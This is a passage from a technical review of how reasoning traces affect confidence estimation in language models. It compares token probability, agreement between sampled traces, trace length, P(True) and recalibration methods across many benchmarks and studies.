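On MathVista, prompted reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 63.6% to 70.4%. The rejection ratio for sequence probability fell from 0.432 to 0.219, while the ratio for agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.684. The table gives the results for both versions of the model, with accuracy measured on single responses.

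| Dataset | Reasoning | Accuracy (%) | Ratio, sequence probability | Ratio, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | None | 63.6 | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| | Prompted | 70.4 | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| | Thinking version | 80.3 | 0.011 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | None | 38.1 | 0.450 | 0.107 |
| | Prompted | 46.0 | 0.123 | 0.434 |
| | Thinking version | 56.6 | 0.357 | 0.455 |
| OK-VQA | None | 55.9 | 0.525 | 0.436 |
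| | Prompted | 52.1 | 0.241 | 0.478 |
| | Thinking version | 56.0 | 0.110 | 0.502 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | None | 79.3 | 0.710 | 0.525 |
| | Prompted | 76.2 | 0.231 | 0.264 |
| | Thinking version | 77.2 | 0.120 | 0.223 |

On all four datasets, sequence probability ranked answers better than agreement without reasoning, but worse with either kind of reasoning. The other three instruction-tuned models followed the same pattern, except that sequence probability still ranked answers better than agreement for Qwen3-VL-32B on OK-VQA after prompted reasoning (0.394 against 0.346). Prompted reasoning lowered the ratio for sequence probability in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, and raised the ratio for agreement in all 12 that didn't involve pets.

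On pets, the ratio for agreement fell for all four models, and for Qwen3-VL-8B it halved. Welch and colleagues' description of agreement as robust under reasoning is too generous for this dataset. Lower accuracy can't explain the fall, because reasoning made every model except Qwen3-VL-8B more accurate on pets. The result also depends somewhat on the measure, since the rank correlation between agreement and correctness rose for two of the models.

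Welch and colleagues say the damage is greater in the Thinking version than under prompting. This holds for sequence probability on three datasets, and on MathVista, mean token entropy ranked answers slightly worse than chance (−0.056). But on MMMU-Pro-Vision, sequence probability did better in the Thinking version (0.357) than under prompting (0.123). The average over ten samples even improved on the same dataset, from 0.447 without reasoning to 0.556. The two versions differ in training as well as in whether they reason, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trace.

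Elsewhere, averaging log probabilities over ten samples helped much less than agreement did. On MathVista, the ratio for averaging fell from 0.440 to 0.279 under prompted reasoning, although it used as many samples as agreement. This is because averaging scores each sampled answer only after that answer's own trace, and detecting disagreement requires comparing answers across traces. In the earlier example with ten traces, averaging each trace's probability for its own preferred answer gives 0.984, while the marginal probability of 42 is 0.592.

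A worse ranking doesn't always make a system worse overall. Welch and colleagues also measured how often a system accepts a wrong answer, averaged over all confidence thresholds. For sequence probability on MathVista, prompted reasoning lowered this average from 0.143 to 0.126 because there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

### Testing the explanation

If the trace inflates confidence whether or not it is right, the answer's probability should rise as much before a wrong answer as before a right one. Welch and colleagues checked this on MathVista by stopping Qwen3-VL-8B at each point in its trace and measuring the probability of the answer it eventually gave. The average probabilities for right and wrong answers rose almost together. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a text model, Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K. Uncertainty fell along both right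 and wrong traces, although the two averages clearly differed in some stretches. So a trace can contain evidence about correctness that is missing from the final probability.

Traces that mention their final answer more often also end with a higher probability for it, even among wrong answers. Agreement was almost unrelated to the number of mentions. The correlation could arise because a model repeats an answer more often when it was confident from the start, so Welch and colleagues also edited the traces. They replaced every exact mention of the predicted answer with a mask, left the final answer unchanged, and recomputed its probability. As a control, they masked the same number of random tokens. The table gives the rejection ratio for sequence probability in Qwen3-VL-8B, using only questions where the trace mentioned the answer.

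| Trace before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Original | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer raised the ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, recovering about 94% of the loss. Masking random tokens raised it only to 0.210. A change in accuracy can't explain the gain, because the same answers were scored before and after masking. Random masking is an imperfect control, however, because a random token usually carries less meaning than the answer, and masking other important words might also have helped.

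On MathVista, masking recovered only about 21% of the loss, probably because a mathematical trace implies its answer even when the answer is hidden. For example, "48 + 24 =" followed by a mask still implies 72. Random masking made the ranking on MathVista worse than chance, probably because it removed numbers and symbols that the working needed. The strong result therefore comes from short factual answers, and the evidence for mathematics is weaker.

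The effect was extreme when a model answered the same questions repeatedly. Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason through and answer 200 MathVista questions over several rounds, keeping all its earlier traces and answers in the conversation. From the second round on, the answer's probability was close to 1. They attribute this to the model repeating itself, since its accuracy was not improving. Asking a model to reconsider in the same conversation is therefore a poor way to check its confidence, at least if the check relies on token probability.

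The length of the trace doesn't explain the inflation. Among the instruction-tuned models, longer traces were associated with lower confidence on every signal, after controlling for whether the answer was right. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found the same for stated confidence in text models, where accuracy was also lower for longer traces. Harder questions tend to get longer traces, though, so these correlations don't show what would happen if a model wrote more about the same question.

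All the models in Welch and colleagues' study read images, which could make the problem worse than in text, because a trace can describe a blurry detail firmly without making it any clearer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested a related effect in text models by giving them finished GSM8K solutions with correct steps but a wrong answer in the last line. Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer in all 200 cases, and Mistral-7B did so in 98% of 500. The rate was 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen2.5-32B, although these larger models were tested with a milder wording of the wrong ending.

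Copying the last line thus seems to be mainly a weakness of smaller models. The 32B model's result is still compatible with implicit answer conditioning, because every earlier step in those solutions pointed to the right answer. Garcia recorded which answer each model gave but not its probability, so the experiment supports one part of the explanation but does not measure overconfidence.

### The effect on calibration error

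Welch and colleagues also report ECE to check whether the confidence values themselves are too high, which the rejection ratio does not measure. Prompted reasoning increased the ECE of sequence probability in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The largest rise was from 0.168 to 0.468, for InternVL3-9B on MMMU-Pro-Vision. The ECE of agreement fell in all 16, including on pets, where agreement had become worse at ranking.

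Rising accuracy can hide overconfidence in these figures. A model that gave every answer a probability of 1 would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so its ECE would fall as it got more answers right. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, the ECE of sequence probability rose only from 0.214 to 0.224, while its rejection ratio halved.

The Thinking version comes close to that extreme. The ECEs of its sequence probability on pets, MMMU-Pro-Vision and MathVista were 0.228, 0.433 and 0.189, nearly equal to its error rates of 0.228, 0.434 and 0.197, as we would expect if nearly every answer had a probability close to 1. The ECE was well below the error rate only on OK-VQA, at 0.341 compared with 0.440. On MathVista, the Thinking version also had a lower ECE than the instruction-tuned version without reasoning, which scored 0.214, even though the Thinking version's sequence probability ranked answers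 almost at random.

Li and colleagues found similar overconfidence in nine text models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They measured calibration on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that was always certain would have an ECE of 50%. The third dataset in the table, BIG-Bench Hard, mixes logic, mathematics and commonsense tasks.

| Dataset | ECE, one-trace probability (%) | ECE, agreement over five samples (%) | AUROC, one-trace probability |
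|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 28.9 | 0.607 |
| MATH | 43.7 | 15.8 | 0.739 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 38.1 | 31.6 | 0.661 |

On GSM8K, the one-trace probability was almost as badly calibrated as assigning every answer a probability of 1. It still ranked answers better than chance on all three datasets, since small differences between values near 1 can help separate right answers from wrong ones. The calibration error would be smaller on easier questions, because a model that is always certain and right 90% of the time has an ECE of only 10%. Li and colleagues didn't run the models without reasoning, so their results don't show how much of the overconfidence the trace caused.

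## Other confidence signals from a single trace

Although the answer's token probability is usually close to 1, the tokens before it can still show where the model was unsure. Researchers have looked for signs of uncertainty in the probabilities of all the tokens, the length of the trace, and the model's reply when asked afterwards whether its answer is correct.

### Token confidence over the trace

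Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, measure how concentrated the model's prediction is at each position $i$. They take the $k$ most likely tokens and average their negative log probabilities:

$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

The score rises with certainty because when one token has nearly all the probability, the others on the list have very little, and their large terms dominate the average. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. The score can exceed 1, so it is not a probability and can only rank traces.

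Averaging $C_i$ over the whole trace can hide a short stretch of low confidence. Fu and colleagues therefore also average over a sliding window, typically 2,048 tokens long. They score a trace by its least confident window, by the mean of its least confident 10% of windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens. These scores require no extra model calls, but they require token probabilities, which proprietary reasoning services don't expose, as *SELFDOUBT* points out.

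Each score comes from one trace, but Fu and colleagues tested the scores by voting over 512 traces per question. On problems from the HMMT 2025 competition, a plain majority vote by DeepSeek-8B, a small reasoning-trained model, was right 69.6% of the time. Weighting the votes by average confidence gave 69.9%, while keeping only the 10% of traces with the most confident endings gave 83.9%. On the same problems, that filter lowered the accuracy of the larger gpt-oss-120b from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's overconfidence on questions it gets wrong.

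Weighting without filtering also did little in a broader test. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote, and the weighted and majority votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

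In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) average the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote to get a confidence score between 0 and 1. They tested five models on GSM8K, GSMHard (a version with larger numbers) and SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the mean over the whole response had a lower ECE than the mean over the answer tokens.

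The mean token probability is not the probability that the answer is right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean had an ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K (82.4% accuracy) but 0.457 on GSMHard (35.0% accuracy). These figures are consistent with a mean of about 0.8 on both sets, so the good match on GSM8K was largely a coincidence. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking on GSM8K, the ECE was only 0.006, but the Brier score was 0.039, barely better than the 0.040 from a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

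### Trace length

An even simpler signal is the number of tokens in the trace, with shorter traces counting as more confident. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) proposed it for reasoning-trained models in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*. Counting tokens takes almost no compute and needs no access to probabilities, but the count can only rank answers by confidence. According to Althoubi's summary, Devic and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning-trained models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and concluded that reasoning training makes length informative.

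Althoubi argues that the format of the answer matters more than whether the model is reasoning. On MATH-500, trace length had a mean AUROC of 0.872 for models that were reasoning and 0.878 for models that were not. The highest value on that benchmark, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training. Across all models, AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues had used knowledge and multiple-choice benchmarks, where length varies little, whereas competition problems differ widely in difficulty and therefore in trace length.

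Length therefore gives more information about the question than about the particular response. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark, but the two length distributions overlapped heavily. Some other signals are proxies for length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 when Althoubi removed the effect of length.

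### P(True): asking the model about its answer

Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) shows the model its own response, asks whether the answer is true or false, and compares the probabilities of the two replies:

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{P(\text{“True”})}{P(\text{“True”})+P(\text{“False”})}$$

This measure is meant as a probability that the answer is right, unlike token confidence or length. It also differs from the same group's P(IK), which depends on the question alone. It requires a second pass over the question and the response. Ma and colleagues reduced the number of tokens to process by 88% on average by adding the true-or-false question to the end of the original response, so the model could reuse its earlier computation. Their version was at least as well calibrated as the standard one in 10 of 15 combinations.

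P(True) was much better calibrated than the answer tokens only for the two Llama models. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, P(True) had an ECE of 0.333, compared with 0.622 for the answer tokens. For the two reasoning-trained models, the two signals' ECEs never differed by more than 0.011.

Ma and colleagues kept the trace fixed, reran the model with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much its predictions for the answer tokens changed. On GSMHard, this method had the lowest ECE for all five models. It takes about five passes, and the result depends heavily on the share of the network switched off. Raising that share from 10% to 15% increased the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K from 0.159 to 0.510 on the tuning examples. Ma and colleagues chose the share using labelled examples, so the comparison with signals that used no labels is not quite fair.

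### How training changes where confidence is useful

Token confidence can be informative in one part of a trace and misleading in another, depending on the model's training. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* by training three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mix of mathematics problems. The first learned through supervised training on a larger model's traces that had reached the right answer, and the second through reinforcement learning (RLVR). The third learned through on-policy distillation, in which the model wrote its own responses and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on them.

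They measured token confidence at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and checked how well it separated questions that a majority vote solved from those it didn't. They also averaged confidence over each finished trace and voted among the most confident 10% of traces. The last column shows the results of applying this filter using only part of each trace. All figures are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

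| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Plain vote (%) | Vote among top 10% (%) | Top 10%, scored on part of the trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 | not tested |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 | 63.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 55.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model tended to be more confident on questions it would answer incorrectly. This held on all four benchmarks, including the largest, MATH-500, where the AUROC was 0.255. Reversing the ranking would give an average AUROC of 0.680, but a user would need labelled questions to know to reverse it.

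Filtering finished traces nevertheless raised this model's accuracy, while it lowered that of the supervised and distilled models by about five points each. More than half of the gain came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the rise amounts to three or four more correct answers.

To explain the difference, Li and colleagues used AIME 2024 to compare the average confidence of right and wrong traces at each point along their length. In the reinforcement-learning model, the two averages were almost the same at the start and separated once the model had settled on an approach. In the supervised model, right traces were more confident for most of their length, so low confidence was a good reason to stop a trace early. However, the averages over finished traces overlapped too much for filtering to work. In the distilled model, right traces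 were more confident early on, but wrong traces were more confident later.

The partial scores in the table follow from these patterns. Li and colleagues used the last 40% of each trace for the supervised and reinforcement-learning models, and the first 60% for the distilled model. The distilled model recovered 1.5 of the five points it had lost, so a plain vote still did better. Choosing which part of the trace to use also requires labelled traces from the same model.

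*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) also found that confidence near the end of a trace generally predicted correctness best. The study used a sliding 64-token window on traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on a larger model's reasoning traces, and tested it on GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. A small neural network given the sequence of confidence values predicted correctness better than their plain average did, so the order of the values carries information too. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* also used the shape of the sequence, predicting correctness from features such as its slope and linearity with an AUROC of up to 0.807.

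### Turning a score into a probability

Any of these scores can become a probability if someone has a set of questions with known answers. Logistic regression, also called Platt scaling, fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the scores $s$ and the right-or-wrong labels:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. Suppose four equally large groups of answers, in order of rising score, are right 20%, 50%, 40% and 90% of the time. Isotonic regression assigns 45% to both middle groups and leaves the other two unchanged. As long as $a$ is positive, neither method reverses the order of two answers, so recalibration can't fix a score that ranks answers badly.

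Ma and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the token-probability signals, with these ECEs before and after:

| Model | Dataset | Answer tokens | Whole response | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.166 → 0.056 | 0.053 → 0.054 | 0.097 → 0.058 |
| | GSMHard | 0.622 → 0.064 | 0.457 → 0.055 | 0.333 → 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 0.042 → 0.015 | 0.006 → 0.007 | 0.035 → 0.015 |
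| | GSMHard | 0.190 → 0.034 | 0.144 → 0.019 | 0.183 → 0.049 |

Fifty labelled examples were enough for a large improvement. GSMHard needed fewer examples than the easier datasets because a small random sample of it contains more confident mistakes. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper whose abstract describes the same comparison, also concludes that recalibration can recover useful signals from badly calibrated estimators.

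Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the answer tokens from 0.062 to 0.019 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on GSM8K, but the resulting Brier score of 0.059 was no better than a constant predictor's 0.058.

Using more of the trace can also improve the ranking. *TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fits a logistic regression to several features of one response, including its length and how the spread of the token predictions changes along it. Over four tasks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its average Brier score was 0.137 and its average AUROC was 0.792. The best single score, the total log probability of the response, reached 0.149 and 0.758 after recalibration on the same kind of labelled data. The tasks mostly call for short answers, so the gain may not carry over to long traces.

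### New kinds of question

A calibrator is fitted to the model's accuracy on one set of questions, and that accuracy may differ on others. For Llama-3.1-8B, Ma and colleagues' logistic calibrator maps a P(True) of 0.9 to about 0.84 when fitted on GSM8K, but to about 0.38 when fitted on GSMHard. Each value suits its own dataset, but someone with a new kind of question doesn't know which to use.

A calibrator fitted on one dataset or model can make calibration worse when applied to another. When Ma and colleagues fitted an isotonic calibrator to Llama's answer-token scores on GSMHard and applied it to GSM8K, the ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.355. Applying the GSM8K fit to GSMHard lowered the ECE from 0.622 to 0.413, compared with 0.064 for a fit on GSMHard's own labels. A fit from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on GSM8K, applied to Llama on the same dataset, raised the ECE to 0.624.

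A confidence predictor's rankings often transfer better than its calibration. Althoubi fitted a predictor to six signals, one of them agreement between samples, and transferred it between model families. In five of six transfers, the AUROC was between 0.806 and 0.864. But a predictor fitted on Gemma-3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo-3 itself.

Trace length was an exception, with its AUROC falling by 0.079 to 0.220 in all eight models between MATH-500 and the other four benchmarks. Part of the drop is probably because two of those four are multiple-choice. A signal can also change direction within one model. In Althoubi's fits for Qwen3-8B, a higher answer-token probability raised the estimated chance that an answer was correct when reasoning was off and lowered it when reasoning was on.

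A calibrator that uses richer evidence about the trace still needs suitable labels. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model's verdicts on each reasoning step to the calibrator. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, this lowered the Brier score from 0.224 with isotonic regression to 0.159. The confidence estimator came from a different dataset, but Yu and colleagues had tuned the calibrator on labelled MuSiQue questions.

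## Agreement between sampled traces as a confidence estimate

A direct way to estimate confidence is to sample several traces for the same question and measure how often they end on the same answer, which a single trace can't show. This needs no labelled questions or access to token probabilities, but it takes several times as much compute as sampling one trace.

### Counting answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method as a way to make models more accurate. Used for confidence, self-consistency has four steps:

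1. Sample $K$ responses to the same question independently, at a temperature above 0.
2. Extract the final answer from each response and convert it to a standard form.
3. Count how many responses end on each answer.
4. Return the most common answer, with its share of the responses as the confidence.

If seven of ten responses to the question about Natalia's clips end on 72 and three end on 24, the method returns 72 with an agreement rate of 0.7.

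Wang and colleagues reasoned that there are usually several ways to reach a right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the GSM8K accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. They found that agreement between samples was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of model uncertainty.

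Counting works because each response is a random draw of a trace and an answer together. The probability that a response ends on answer $a$ is that answer's marginal probability, so the expected value of its share is the same:

$$\hat p(a)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[a_i=a],\qquad \mathbb E[\hat p(a)]=p(a\mid x)$$

Traces tend to appear in the sample in proportion to their probability, so the share that reach a given answer estimates that answer's marginal probability. A high share doesn't mean that the answer is right, just as a high marginal probability doesn't.

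### Averaging probabilities instead

Someone with access to token probabilities can replace each vote with the probability the model gives to the answer after that trace:

$$\tilde p(a)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(a\mid x,z_i)$$

This average has the same expected value as the count but a lower variance, because it removes the randomness in drawing an answer once the trace is fixed. That randomness is usually small, though. In the earlier example with ten equally likely traces, the typical error in estimating the marginal probability of 42 from ten samples falls only from 0.155 to 0.150. Averaging also requires scoring every candidate answer after every trace.

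Marginal sharpening, the decoding method of Arzhantsev and colleagues, uses these probabilities to choose an answer rather than report a confidence. It samples several traces and then writes one answer token by token, favouring tokens that are likely after all of the traces. It is designed to sample answers in proportion to $p(a\mid x)^{\alpha}$. As $\alpha$ grows, it approaches always choosing the answer with the highest marginal probability, as a majority vote does with enough samples.

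Marginal sharpening doesn't require answers to match exactly. Two programs can do the same job with different code, and majority voting would count them as different answers. In Arzhantsev and colleagues' tests, marginal sharpening was the most accurate method on code, but on mathematics it only came close to majority voting.

### Sampling error and upward bias

An agreement rate from a few samples is a rough estimate. If an answer's true marginal is $p$, its share among $K$ samples has a standard error of

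$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

If a model's marginal probability of giving an answer is 0.7, the standard error of the agreement estimate is 0.145 with 10 samples and 0.065 with 50. Agreement of 0.7 across 10 samples is therefore compatible with a marginal probability of 0.5 or 0.9. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

The agreement rate is also biased upward, because it is measured on whichever answer gets the most votes. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5. Ten samples split five to five only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise one answer leads by chance. The leading answer's share therefore averages 0.62. If one of the two answers is right, the majority vote is correct half the time, so sampling alone makes the confidence too high by 0.12 on average.

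| Samples | Standard error at a true share of 0.7 | Average top share of two equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.205 | 0.688 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.623 |
| 20 | 0.102 | 0.588 |
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.556 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.540 |

The bias nearly disappears when one answer is much more likely than the others, because that answer then wins almost every time. It disappears completely if the user fixes an answer first, samples new responses and counts how many match. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) measure agreement this way in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. The count must exclude the fixed response, because including it would inflate the answer's average share. For example, with ten responses in total, an answer with a marginal probability of 0.5 would have an average share of 0.55.

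### The effect of temperature

Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. In the earlier example with two tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the first token's probability from 0.73 to 0.88. If each token led to a different answer, a vote over many samples would return the same answer at both temperatures, but the agreement would rise from about 0.73 to about 0.88. At temperature 0, agreement is normally 1 on every question, so it can't be used to judge which answers are more likely to be correct.

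In *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023) tried sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 0.7 with Meta's LLaMA2-70B and found that agreement was better calibrated than at 1.0. The best temperature differed by dataset. Zollo and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for reasoning-trained models and found no significant difference in calibration.

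### Deciding which answers are the same

Counting answers also requires deciding when two differently worded ones mean the same thing. For short factual answers, Zollo and colleagues counted two as equal if a small language model judged that each implied the other. Plain string matching gave similar results. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that compares whole responses by meaning and also extends to long answers. It reports that the method's ECE on short answers was close to that of ordinary voting.

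Long outputs may not fall into clear groups. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, instead score an output by its average similarity to the other samples. This assumes that correct outputs resemble the rest more than wrong ones do. They tested this assumption with one-sided t-tests on the similarities, using eight datasets of question answering, summarisation and database queries, and found that it held widely. A single question often provides too few samples for such a test, so they also pooled questions into groups.

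No grouping rule helps when a question has several right answers. A model that chooses evenly among 11, 13, 17 and 19 when asked for a prime between 10 and 20 is always right, but its agreement rate is close to 0.25 with many samples. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports a milder effect in one model, whose agreement-based confidence fell from 36.0% on questions with one right answer to 30.4% on questions with six, while its stated confidence stayed at 96.2%.

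### Entropy and the gap between the top two answers

The agreement rate ignores how the remaining votes are distributed. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared it with two measures that take them into account. One is the gap between the shares of the first and second answers. The other is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the votes are spread. If the samples contain $m$ distinct answers with shares $p_1,\dots,p_m$, the score is

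$$1+\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j\log p_j.$$

It is 0 when all the answers found are equally common and approaches 1 when nearly all the votes go to one answer. Four invented sets of ten votes show how the measures differ:

| Votes | Agreement rate | Gap | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

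Both alternatives distinguish a near tie between the top answers from a clear lead over scattered errors, but only the agreement rate estimates a marginal probability. The alternatives usually give lower values, which can improve calibration when the agreement rate is too high and worsen it when the rate is about right.

Lyu and colleagues tested the measures on nine reasoning datasets, with 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4. The table gives Brier scores averaged over task types and five prompting styles, one of which asked for an answer without reasoning. The last column shows the best competing signal they tested on each model.

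| Model | Agreement rate | Gap | Entropy score | Best other signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 (P(True)) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 (stated in words) |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 (stated in words) |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 (token probability) |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.220 | 0.384 (token probability) |

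All three measures beat the competing signals on every model in the table. The differences among the three are smaller, and none is best everywhere. Lyu and colleagues suggest the gap as a default, but its results elsewhere are mixed. In a later test in *Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), using the gap instead of the agreement rate raised GPT-3.5-turbo's ECE on GSM8K from 0.081 to 0.170. The same change lowered the ECE of Qwen-turbo, whose agreement rate overstated its accuracy, from 0.154 to 0.127.

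### Weighting the votes by confidence

A vote can also count for more when the model is more confident in that response. Taubenfeld and colleagues give response $i$, with confidence $c_i$, the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(c_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(c_j/\tau)}$$

and return the answer with the largest total weight. A very large $\tau$ makes this a plain vote, while a very small one picks the answer of the single most confident response. They chose $\tau$ separately for each model and confidence signal, using a tenth of the questions.

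Across nine instruction-tuned models and four benchmarks, a plain vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match the accuracy of ten votes weighted by P(True). Weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms at ten samples, but accuracy rises slowly after the first few votes, so a plain vote needs many more samples to make up even a small difference. The small gain may partly explain why Althoubi, who compared accuracy at a fixed eight samples, found no weighting scheme that significantly beat a plain vote.

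The choice of weights also affects accuracy. When Wang and colleagues weighted votes by the probability of the whole response, PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K was 59.9%, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. Adjusting the probability for length brought it back to 74.1%, because the adjusted weights were nearly equal. All these results measure how often the winning answer is correct and don't show that its weighted share is a calibrated confidence.

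### Changing how the model produces its samples

Kabra and colleagues tested whether agreement is better calibrated when the model writes each trace as a program, which a computer runs to get the answer. Running the program prevents arithmetic slips that can make answers disagree even when the reasoning before them is sound. With ten samples per question, programs gave a lower ECE than ordinary text in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. ECE was lower in all ten combinations with OpenAI models but only five of the ten with LLaMA models.

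Higher accuracy accounts for some of the improvement in calibration. On an object-counting task, for example, programs raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 59.2% to 98.0% and lowered its ECE from 0.29 to 0.02. After controlling for accuracy, Kabra and colleagues still found that programs lowered ECE by 0.103 for the OpenAI models, but found no significant effect for LLaMA.

In Huang and colleagues' method, Mirror-Consistency, whenever a new response differs from the majority so far, the model compares the two and writes a list of points to check, which goes into the prompt for the next response. Ten answers take 19 model calls, so they compared the method with a plain vote over 20 samples. The table gives the ECE of the agreement rate.

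| Model | Dataset | Plain vote | Mirror-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | GSM8K | 0.081 | 0.039 |
| | SVAMP | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Qwen-turbo | GSM8K | 0.154 | 0.102 |
| | SVAMP | 0.196 | 0.103 |

The method also made the answers more accurate in all four cases, which reduces overconfidence even if the agreement rates stay the same. Its samples are no longer independent, so the share that give the most common answer doesn't estimate the original model's marginal probability of that answer. The samples also have to run one after another, whereas ordinary samples can run in parallel.

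### Results for reasoning-trained models

The models in those studies wrote short traces. Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning-trained models on two mathematics datasets and six of them on three question-answering datasets, giving 36 combinations of model and dataset. They sampled one response to each question and measured the share of 100 further responses that gave the same answer. The other signals in the table are the average token probability over the whole response, the average over the answer tokens alone, and the confidence the model stated when asked afterwards.

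| Signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE, mathematics | ECE, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 | 0.102 | 0.293 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 | 0.147 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 | 0.135 | 0.401 |
| Agreement, 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 | 0.037 | 0.144 |

Agreement was much better than the other signals on every measure. It even ranked answers better than a predictor (AUROC 0.732) that Zollo and colleagues trained on single responses labeled for correctness. The predictor had a lower ECE, 0.051, because it had learned from the labels how often the model was right.

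The calibration error of agreement was nearly four times as high on question answering as on mathematics. One likely reason is that a model can recall the same wrong fact in every trace. The link between agreement and correctness also varies in other tests. Ding found a positive rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve settings, but it never exceeded 0.6.

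With only a few samples, agreement can do worse than stated confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning-trained models on 17 tasks, using one to eight samples. They averaged stated confidence over the responses that gave the majority answer. They also tried a simple average of that number and the agreement rate. The table gives AUROCs.

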